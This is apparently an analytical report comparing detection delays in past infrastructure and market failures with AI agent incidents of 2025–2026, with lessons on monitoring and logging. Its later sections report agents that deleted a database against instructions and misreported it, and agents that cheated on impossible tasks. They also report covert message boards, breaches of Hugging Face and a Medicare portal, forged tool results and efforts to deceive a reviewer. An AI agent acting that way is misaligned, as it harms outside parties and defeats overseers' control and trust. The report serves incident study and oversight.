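| Blackout in the US and Canada, 14 August 2003 | Readings from many power companies, often on clocks that disagreed | Low voltage in Ohio, 1:13 p.m. | About 90 minutes for the failed alarm software | The grid broke into separate parts |
| Flash crash in US markets, 6 May 2010 | Orders and trades, kept separately by each market | Far fewer offers to buy futures, before 2:30 p.m. | Moments after the sharpest drop | A five-second pause in futures trading |
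| Knight Capital's faulty orders, 1 August 2012 | Orders, trades and positions | Error emails from 8:01 a.m. | Almost none once trading began at 9:30 | Knight stopped sending orders after 45 minutes |
| Amazon Web Services outage, 19–20 October 2025 | Error rates, server checks and address records | Failed connections, 11:48 p.m. | Almost none for the first fault, 82 minutes for a later one | Engineers repaired records by hand and limited incoming work |

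Every failure showed a sign before most of the harm occurred. In two of them people noticed the trouble almost at once, but noticing it was often not enough to prevent the harm.

### The silent alarm in Ohio

The 2003 blackout began at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* describes an operator who was concerned about low voltage as early as 1:13 p.m. and asked for support. According to IT World Canada, the company's alarm software was a key program that gave operators visual and audible signals of events. It stopped working at 2:14 p.m. and gave no signal that it had failed.

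Three high-voltage lines then touched trees and switched off, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41 p.m., without the operators knowing. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* recounts that they "took no action" that might have contained the outage. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about odd readings, but the operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms. They didn't recognise that the alarms weren't working until about 3:42.

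Each time a line was lost, its load shifted to the others. At 4:06 p.m. a protective relay, which disconnects a line to prevent damage, switched off a fourth major line because it was overloaded. By 4:13 most of the collapse was over, and 50 million people had lost power. The operators had about an hour to act before the relay switched off that line, but no one could have done much in the seven minutes after it.

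The final investigation found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That would have meant deliberately cutting off customers, which an operator is unlikely to do when the screen shows no alarms.

An alarm that stays silent can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken. Engineers usually tell the two apart with a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends every minute even when it has nothing to report. If the signal stops, a separate program alerts someone. A heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running, so a retailer might also send its monitor a fake order for 10,000 bottles every hour and check that an alert arrives.

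The task force also faulted FirstEnergy for not using an effective contingency analysis, a simulation that removes one line at a time from a model of the grid and checks whether the remaining lines can carry the load. While every line is still working, it can warn operators that a single failure would cause an overload.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability, blames the decisions, actions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This distinction is useful because better alarm software alone would still have left nobody responsible for checking that it worked.

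### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Knight Capital, a US brokerage that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had hardly any alarms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how one missed server cost Knight more than $460 million.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. On 1 August,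 orders that reached the eighth server therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was full.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody used them to find the problem after trading began. A retailer that sends its agents' warnings to a shared inbox has the same weakness, however good the warnings are.

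Once the market opened, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Senior staff immediately saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to any order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

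An automatic limit would have kept Knight's unwanted positions far smaller. They reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they built up at a steady rate over 45 minutes, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit within the first second.

Knight's engineers instead looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback was based on a wrong diagnosis and made in a live market, though rolling back the latest change is often sensible. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting the router before investigating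 would have been much cheaper.

Two simple checks could have caught the fault. Before the market opened, a second technician could have compared the eight servers. Once trading began, a program could have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Anyone could see that 212 orders shouldn't become millions, even without knowing about Power Peg. The second check suits AI agents well because it works even if nobody understands why the agent is misbehaving. If a restocking job calls for one order and the agent has sent 30, software can stop it from sending more.

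A US rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits. Knight's chief executive had signed a compliance certificate five months before the failure, but it mistakenly confirmed only that "processes" existed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send faulty orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

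### The flash crash and its five-second pause

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a program detected the trouble and stopped it without identifying the cause. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's executive summary.

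One afternoon when traders were nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, or 5,400 if volume tripled.

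High volume, normally a sign of plenty of buyers, was misleading that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume led the selling program to sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

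At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second triggered the pause. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The exchange had stopped the cascade without finding or stopping its source, the selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose.

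Pauses had a much worse effect on individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their software to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check whether it was real. The fall in futures triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Each was a reasonable precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. A few trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000.

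Companies that rely on AI agents could repeat this mistake. If 3,000 shops each pause their purchasing agents when a supplier's prices look odd, the supplier may lose most of its orders in a minute, and its own software may treat that as a second emergency. The futures exchange avoided the problem because it paused and restarted everyone together.

In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee found that the five-second pause worked effectively that day but doubted that it would be enough if real news caused the fall. A series of five-second pauses would be too short for people who have to review their systems before they return to the market, so only machines would be left to respond. The committee therefore suggested a second layer of safeguards with longer timeframes.

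A pause also helps only if something corrects the error during it. Traders could see that futures had become cheap, and they had a financial reason to buy. But if the retailer's payment agent waits five seconds and then continues, the order for 240 cases is still wrong, because the wait gives nobody a reason to question it.

### Twelve more hours at AWS

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, lasted about 14 and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains why the rest of the recovery took so long.

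The fault was in the automatic upkeep of DNS records, which tell computers the network address that belongs to a name. Several copies of a program updated the records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. It went wrong like this:

1. One copy checked that its plan for the records was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
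3. The delayed copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB's name without any address.

Connections began to fail immediately, at 11:48 p.m., and engineers started work at once. They identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored all of them by 2:25 a.m.

The recovery then caused another problem. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them and now tried to re-register them all. There were so many that registrations expired before the system could finish them, so it kept requeuing them and made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which solved the problem by 5:28.

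The backlog led to another failure. New servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed their health checks, and the checking system repeatedly removed them and put them back. Errors began at 5:30 a.m., but AWS's monitoring didn't detect the problem until 6:52, when staff had already been dealing with the outage for seven hours. AWS doesn't explain why detection took so long.

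An automatic safeguard then took capacity away from customers because it relied on the faulty checks. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy machines back. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity the safeguard can remove. Automatic stops for AI agents need a similar limit. For example, a monitor could pause two of a company's agents by itself but need a person's approval to pause 50, so that a bad reading can't shut the company down.

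One smaller failure closely resembles the olive oil order. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system kept responding but returned invalid data, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

### Alerts, clocks and the audit trail

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time and to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must do this monitoring. The regulation also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

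The five-second deadline applies only to the alert, not the response. At Knight's rate, unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in five seconds, and Knight's staff saw the positions early anyway. The automatic limits and the kill function would have helped Knight more, so a company that adopts only the five-second rule for its AI agents would leave out the more useful controls.

Delegated Regulation 2017/574 required high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, and allowed one second for trades agreed by voice. Regulation 2025/1155 replaced these rules in 2025. In the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged about 1,900 contracts a second at the peak, so a clock one second off could put well over a thousand contracts in the wrong order. AI agents mostly act more slowly than high-frequency traders. An accuracy of a tenth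 of a second would be plenty for the retailer and its supplier, and free internet time services can usually provide it.

In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail collects the history of each order in shares and options, from the customer's broker through any other firms to the trade or cancellation. Each firm reports its own part under its own order number, and a central system joins the parts. Distributed tracing similarly joins records from different parts of a company's software.

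The Consolidated Audit Trail is meant to help regulators reconstruct market events afterward. The official report on the flash crash appeared almost five months after the event, partly because investigators had to assemble data from many markets. The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time, but after objections about the cost it settled for 8 a.m. on the next trading day. If the system had existed when Knight failed, the first reports would have been due nearly 22 hours after the last faulty order, so regulators could have explained the failure sooner but not stopped it.

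### Price bands and grid measurement

US regulators also redesigned market pauses. The first version, introduced after the flash crash, stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The advisory committee pointed out that a single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, and that trading stayed paused even if buyers returned after ten seconds. It favoured blocking trades outside a set price band, with a full pause only if the band didn't help.

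Since 2013, markets have kept each share's price within a band, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A band would work for purchasing agents too. If a monitor flags the olive oil order, the retailer could let the agent keep buying ordinary quantities from known suppliers and hold everything else, so the shop would still get its milk while someone checks the flagged order.

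Power companies invested in phasor measurement units, each of which records the voltage and current at one point on the grid, often 30 or 60 times a second, and stamps each reading with the time from GPS satellites. Conventional readings typically reach a control room only every few seconds, and those from different points may not be taken at exactly the same moment.

The shared time lets operators compare places hundreds of kilometres apart. Grid voltage rises and falls in waves, and the phase angle measures how far the wave in one place is ahead of the wave in another. A growing angle between two regions suggests that the lines connecting them are under strain. If such units had been in place in 2003, with an agreement to share the data, a neighbouring company could have seen trouble around Cleveland without relying on FirstEnergy's alarm software.

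### What AI agents lack

Trading firms and power companies know in advance what to measure. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and a deviation of even a fraction of a hertz is a warning anywhere on the grid. Trading firms can track the price of every share. An AI agent's payments and orders also have amounts, so most trading controls would work for them with little change. But a numerical limit can't catch an email that reveals a customer's address or a misleading note in an agent's memory, so a monitor has to read the text.

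Familiar metrics can mislead even when they are measured correctly. The selling program in the flash crash tracked trading volume, which was a poor guide to how many buyers were left. A company that counts its agents' completed tasks could make a similar mistake, because agents that keep redoing one another's work also complete many tasks.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with traditional automation. Agents can create new sequences of actions, use outside tools and change their approach as they work. Knight's router could send wrong orders, but it couldn't switch to a different kind of action, such as emailing a supplier. The survey covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four, including too little monitoring during operation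 and inadequate human oversight.

Al-Refai and colleagues want a shared framework modelled on graded certification in aviation and car safety, where more dangerous functions need stronger proof. They cite a safety standard under which engineers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it is outside them and switch to a safe fallback. This could work for a purchasing agent that buys 400 known products from six suppliers, with a human buyer as the fallback. It is much harder for a general assistant with access to email, files and a web browser, because nobody can list the conditions it will meet. Certifying the tools is more realistic than certifying every possible plan, because a tool such as one for placing orders has only a few functions, and engineers can test its limits regardless of the agent's plan.

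Markets also have points where someone can stop all trading at once. Every E-Mini order passes through one exchange, so a single program could pause them all. The retailer's order, payment and truck booking, however, pass through three unrelated companies. A payment network, or a firm that supplies the same agent to thousands of shops, could stop part of the traffic, but neither would see the whole chain.

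Common rules were necessary even in these industries. In 2003 the reliability rules for the North American grid were voluntary. The first of the investigators' 46 recommendations was to make them mandatory, which the United States did in 2007. The SEC can require every broker and exchange to report orders and accept the same trading pauses. No regulator has comparable authority over all the companies whose AI agents might handle one order, and AI laws mostly place duties on each company separately.

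A common authority can also undo damage. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Some firms became less willing to trade because they were unsure which trades would be cancelled, so regulators later clarified the criteria. The retailer has nobody who could cancel the oil, the payment and the truck in one decision.

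## How quickly AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 were noticed

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 took between 15 minutes and several months to detect. Where the exact delay is unclear, the table gives an upper limit, which is the time until the exposure ended or the company publicly disclosed the incident. The true delay may be much shorter.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and from what | Detection delay | Disclosure |
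|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database | July 2025 | The customer, from the missing data | Probably under a day | July 2025, by the customer |
| An Anthropic model breached outside systems | January 2026 | Unclear | At most eight months | September 2026 |
| An internal agent at Meta exposed data | March 2026 | Unclear | At most two hours | March 2026 |
| Three breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | At most four months | 30 July 2026 |
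| An OpenAI agent was active in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, record unclear | Six to eleven weeks | Government told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face breach, as Hugging Face saw it | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from security signals | At most 58 hours | 16 July |
| The same breach, as OpenAI saw it | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI, from an alert and matching credentials | Nine days | 21 July |
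| An OpenAI training run reached the internet | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | 15 minutes | Late September |

In the Replit case, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He found out because his data was gone. The agent incorrectly told him that nobody could restore it.

A deletion is easy to notice because someone misses the data. An agent that enters a system where it doesn't belong may leave everything in place, so the owner has no reason to look. That may partly explain why OpenAI didn't learn until August about its agent's activity in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

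OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the event. It had known about the event for 10 to 40 of those days, and a faster monitor would not have shortened that part of the delay.

The January breach is the least certain entry. Security Arsenal (2026), a security firm's blog, reports that it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was the fourth such incident Anthropic had acknowledged. The eight months run from the breach to its disclosure, and Anthropic may have known about the breach for much of that time.

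### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The companies involved have published an unusual amount about the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders can follow who knew what and when. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software and a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the test.

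OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI's staff then came across the problem three times before the breach:

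- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The report describes no response.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop.
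- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, replaced it and closed the gaps it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the board existed or how much it mattered.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC).

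Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" better describes the 27 June alert. It came at most 28 hours after the agents gained administrator rights on the evening of 26 June, and two weeks before the breach. The responders didn't discover those rights until 5 July, but they had seen enough on 27 June to stop the test.

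Their decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, and an agent that probes a network during such a test can look like it is doing its job. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Replacing the store erased the messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI notes that it trained the research model behind most of the activity during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. Agents running on that model set up a new board less than a day after the tests restarted. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which models learned to collaborate through an approved tool. If so, a failure that goes uncorrected during training can spread to every later copy of the model, even copies that never exchange messages with the agents that started it.

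### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday, 11 July. Their last known action came at 2:14 p.m. on Monday, after Hugging Face had cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the company detected it between 43 and 58 hours after the agents first obtained the data.

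Accounts differ on how well the company's monitoring worked. The disclosure credits software that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of a later and longer report, says that several security tools produced signals but nobody connected them during the attack. The alerts also didn't get the severity rating they deserved. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals only after the attack ended.

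Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend contributed to the delay, although the company doesn't say so.

The number of failed attempts made detection harder. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces parts of the company's longer report, counts about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most failed, hiding the few that worked. A monitor would have produced thousands of alerts if it reacted to every failed attempt, and missed most of the evidence if it ignored them.

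### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data.

At 12:03 p.m. on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package store. Nothing yet connected the activity to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m., five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

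On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had saved to an account with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to report a leak. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

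These matches linked two companies' records as a trace identifier would, but only by luck, because nobody had designed a credential or a server name for that purpose. An identifier scheme like those proposed for purchasing agents might not have helped, because an agent that breaks into a system has no reason to present a token naming its owner.

After the source was found, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

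The public learned what had happened in stages. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published eight days later, still listed as an open question when OpenAI had realised this. OpenAI gave the date in August, first in a conference talk and then in the technical report, which appeared 44 days after the attack ended.

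### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators had several kinds of records to work with, and people had read some of them long before the breach.

| Record | Where it was | Who read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | OpenAI | Responders, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Message boards | OpenAI | An internal team around 26 May and responders on 27 June. OpenAI copied the main July board on 20 July |
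| Agents' transcripts, with their written reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI's investigators after the July alert, and outside researchers from 29 July |
| Security signals and platform logs | Hugging Face | Its monitoring software and staff, probably by 13 July |
| Agents' logs on an outside system they had taken over | A third party | Hugging Face, while it was stopping the intrusion |

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions mainly from the agents' logs, which it matched with its own. This was possible only because it managed to retrieve the agents' logs during its response. Reading the logs by hand was impractical, so the company used language models. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it ran on its own computers, and says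 the analysis took hours instead of days.

OpenAI brought in outside researchers for its side of the story. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe their method in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI supplied a copy of the part of the package store that contained the main message board, with about 20 million entries. The agents had begun their messages with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to 1.2 million.
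2. Many of those entries were fragments, because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Putting them together produced about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.
3. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it searched instead for any agent that had touched the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 in all.
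4. The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.
5. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them. They checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

The change in step 3 mattered because a search for signs of an intrusion finds the attackers but can miss agents that only supplied them with ideas or files.

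METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. To test how complete the records were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts end early, and others lost pieces when an agent's working environment was reset.

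Agents had also falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would be harder to find. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator rights over the store. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board much before then, but can't rule it out. Regular fingerprints of the store, kept on a separate system, could have shown whether they did.

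METR's researchers couldn't read 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

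GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for their analysis, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have. Its totals are probably sound, because people can check a count of messages fairly easily, but its accounts of what individual agents intended deserve more caution.

### Unrecorded, unread and not passed on

An incident can go unnoticed because nobody recorded it, because nobody read the record, or because whoever read it didn't tell the people who needed to know. All three happened in the Hugging Face case, to very different degrees.

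Missing records contributed least to the delay. The transcripts lacked times and some passages, and agents sometimes communicated in places that the board's copy doesn't cover. These gaps slowed the reconstruction but don't explain why OpenAI was late. Hugging Face would have been much worse off without the logs it retrieved during its response.

It mattered more that existing records went unread. While planning, the agents wrote tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own computers, mostly about how to cheat on the test. Their transcripts also contained their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning mostly didn't cover research runs like these.

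OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training continued. A monitor that counted only how often agents made contact would have shown little change.

The most damaging failure was that people who had read a record did not pass it on effectively. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about it eight days later. Better logs would not have fixed this. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause a system. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so under these rules the activity of 27 June would presumably have reached someone more senior.

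That decision doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings, because the responders read the alert, understood much of it and judged it harmless. An escalation rule helps with such a mistake only if it doesn't let the first person who reads the alert decide whether to escalate it.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn what its agent had done, and then at least ten days to tell the government. It's unclear whether OpenAI learned late because the record was missing or because nobody had read it. In the September training run, the alert reached a person within minutes, but the failed shutdown then caused a long delay.

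### Which incidents were cascades

The Hugging Face breach was a cascade in which agents acted on what other agents had found. METR concludes that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. One agent coordinated others by sending hundreds of assignments, which they split up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The damage also spread from OpenAI's systems to Hugging Face and to accounts at other companies.

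A false belief spread in the same way. The agents thought a reviewer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They got the idea from the research paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such reviewer. New agents picked up the belief from the board, and over the following days the agents devoted much of their work to trying to deceive this imagined reviewer. This fits the laboratory experiments, where errors spread most easily when later agents had no way to check them.

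The breach also had a shared cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and these tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat before they had read any messages. Pausing the agent that founded the main board would therefore have achieved little, and other agents had already started a different board about five hours earlier. OpenAI was right to stop the whole test on 19 July, because the failure could have started in hundreds of places.

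The other incidents look simpler. Replit's agent damaged one database, and the September training run involved one model, which OpenAI could stop training. As far as the public record goes, the Medicare case involved one agent and one outside system. Anthropic's breaches happened during separate tests, so they are more likely to have resulted from similar test conditions than from one breach leading to the next.

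The Meta case is harder to classify. According to press accounts, an employee followed advice that an agent had posted on an internal forum, which exposed the data to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it. The mistake passed through only one person before it stopped, but a trace of the agent's tool calls alone would not have captured that chain.

Only one of these incidents is clearly a cascade among agents, and it happened in a test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. It is strong evidence that such a cascade can happen, but a retailer can't use it to estimate how likely one is among ordinary purchasing agents.

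### Failures that never become case reports

Companies rarely publish failures they catch early. Suppose a company has 200 failures in a year, stops 190 within a minute and takes weeks to notice the other ten. If it publishes two of the 190 and eight of the ten, 80% of its published failures took weeks to notice, compared with 5% of all its failures. So the delays in the table can't be used to estimate the average delay across all failures.

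Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing, and counting them would lengthen the delays. Their absence distorts comparisons over time. If a failure in September 2026 takes eight months to notice, nobody will hear of it before May 2027. The most recent incidents in any such table therefore tend to have short delays, so the 15-minute delay in September is weak evidence that detection has improved since January.

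OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigation didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's own response or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says no removal affected its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and check whether a developer's planned remedies would work. It expects these could take weeks or months each.

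Measuring how quickly companies notice their agents' failures would require data on all the failures they found, including those they stopped at once, and on the number of actions their agents took. Five late discoveries in a million actions is a much lower rate than five in a thousand.

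## Why records stay incomplete, and what the law requires

Many companies couldn't compile such data even if they wanted to, because their records of their agents' actions have gaps. Some gaps exist because agent frameworks record actions inconsistently, and better software can close those. Others have causes outside the software: the cost of reading logs, privacy law, records scattered among several companies, competition, and too few people to review alerts. Governments have begun to require some of these records, along with reports of serious incidents, but most reporting deadlines are measured in days.

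### What the NIST workshops can show

Rao and colleagues collected these obstacles in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people through its AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of more than 250. About 200 participants came from outside government. Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted statements from the notes and excerpts from 87 papers by topic.

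The barriers include cost, privacy, competitive pressure, a shortage of qualified staff, and the difficulty of logging across distributed infrastructure (systems whose parts run on separate computers). The evidence is thin for some of these. For distributed logging, the report cites a brief remark from attendees and a few papers, although NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, highlights this barrier.

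A study like this can show that practitioners run into a problem and how they explain it, but not how many companies have the problem or which barrier matters most. NIST asked participants to name barriers, so it was bound to hear about some, and one talkative person could supply many of the statements. Companies that don't monitor their agents had little reason to attend. The literature search began with five papers that NIST's experts chose, and two of the report's outside reviewers had co-written some of them.

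The material is also old for this field, since it ends in June 2025, before the incidents at Replit, Meta and Hugging Face. The barriers are still plausible, but we need to check how each one works and whether the usual remedy helps.

### Storing logs is cheap, but reading them isn't

Cost is one reason records stay incomplete. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They write that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, retaining and processing the logs becomes too expensive to be practical.

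As a test, suppose the software firm behind the purchasing agent runs 10,000 agent jobs a day. Each job makes 20 tool calls, with one model call before each, for a total of 200,000 tool calls a day. The text the model receives grows steadily to 40,000 word fragments by the end of a job, so the average call contains 20,000. Each fragment takes four bytes. The prices below are round assumptions, not supplier quotes.

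| Task | Daily amount | Assumed price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the full input of every call for six months | 16 GB (2,880 GB after 180 days) | $0.02 per GB per month | About $58 |
| Load the logs into a searchable service | 16 GB | $0.50 per GB | $240 |
| Have a model read the full input of every call | 4 billion fragments | $1 per million | $120,000 |
| Have a model read each job once, at the end | 400 million fragments | $1 per million | $12,000 |

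On these assumptions, checking every call costs about 400 times as much as storing the logs and making them searchable. The ratio would be the same for a bank with a hundred times the traffic, because both costs would rise a hundredfold. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore probably right about processing but too pessimistic about retention. The estimate leaves out the cost of engineers to build and maintain the logging, which may well exceed the cost of storage.

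Reading each job once at the end is ten times cheaper, but by then the order has gone out.

Keeping only a sample of records is the usual way to limit cost, but as with Google's Dapper, it will probably miss a mistake that happens only once. It also breaks the chain of records when agents sample independently. If four agents each keep a random 10% of their records, all four records of the same order survive for about one order in 10,000. If the later agents keep records for the same orders as the first, the whole chain survives for about one order in ten.

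Storing records costs less than having a model read them, so the firm should record everything and have the model read only a sample. It would miss some failures as they happen but could still investigate all of them later.

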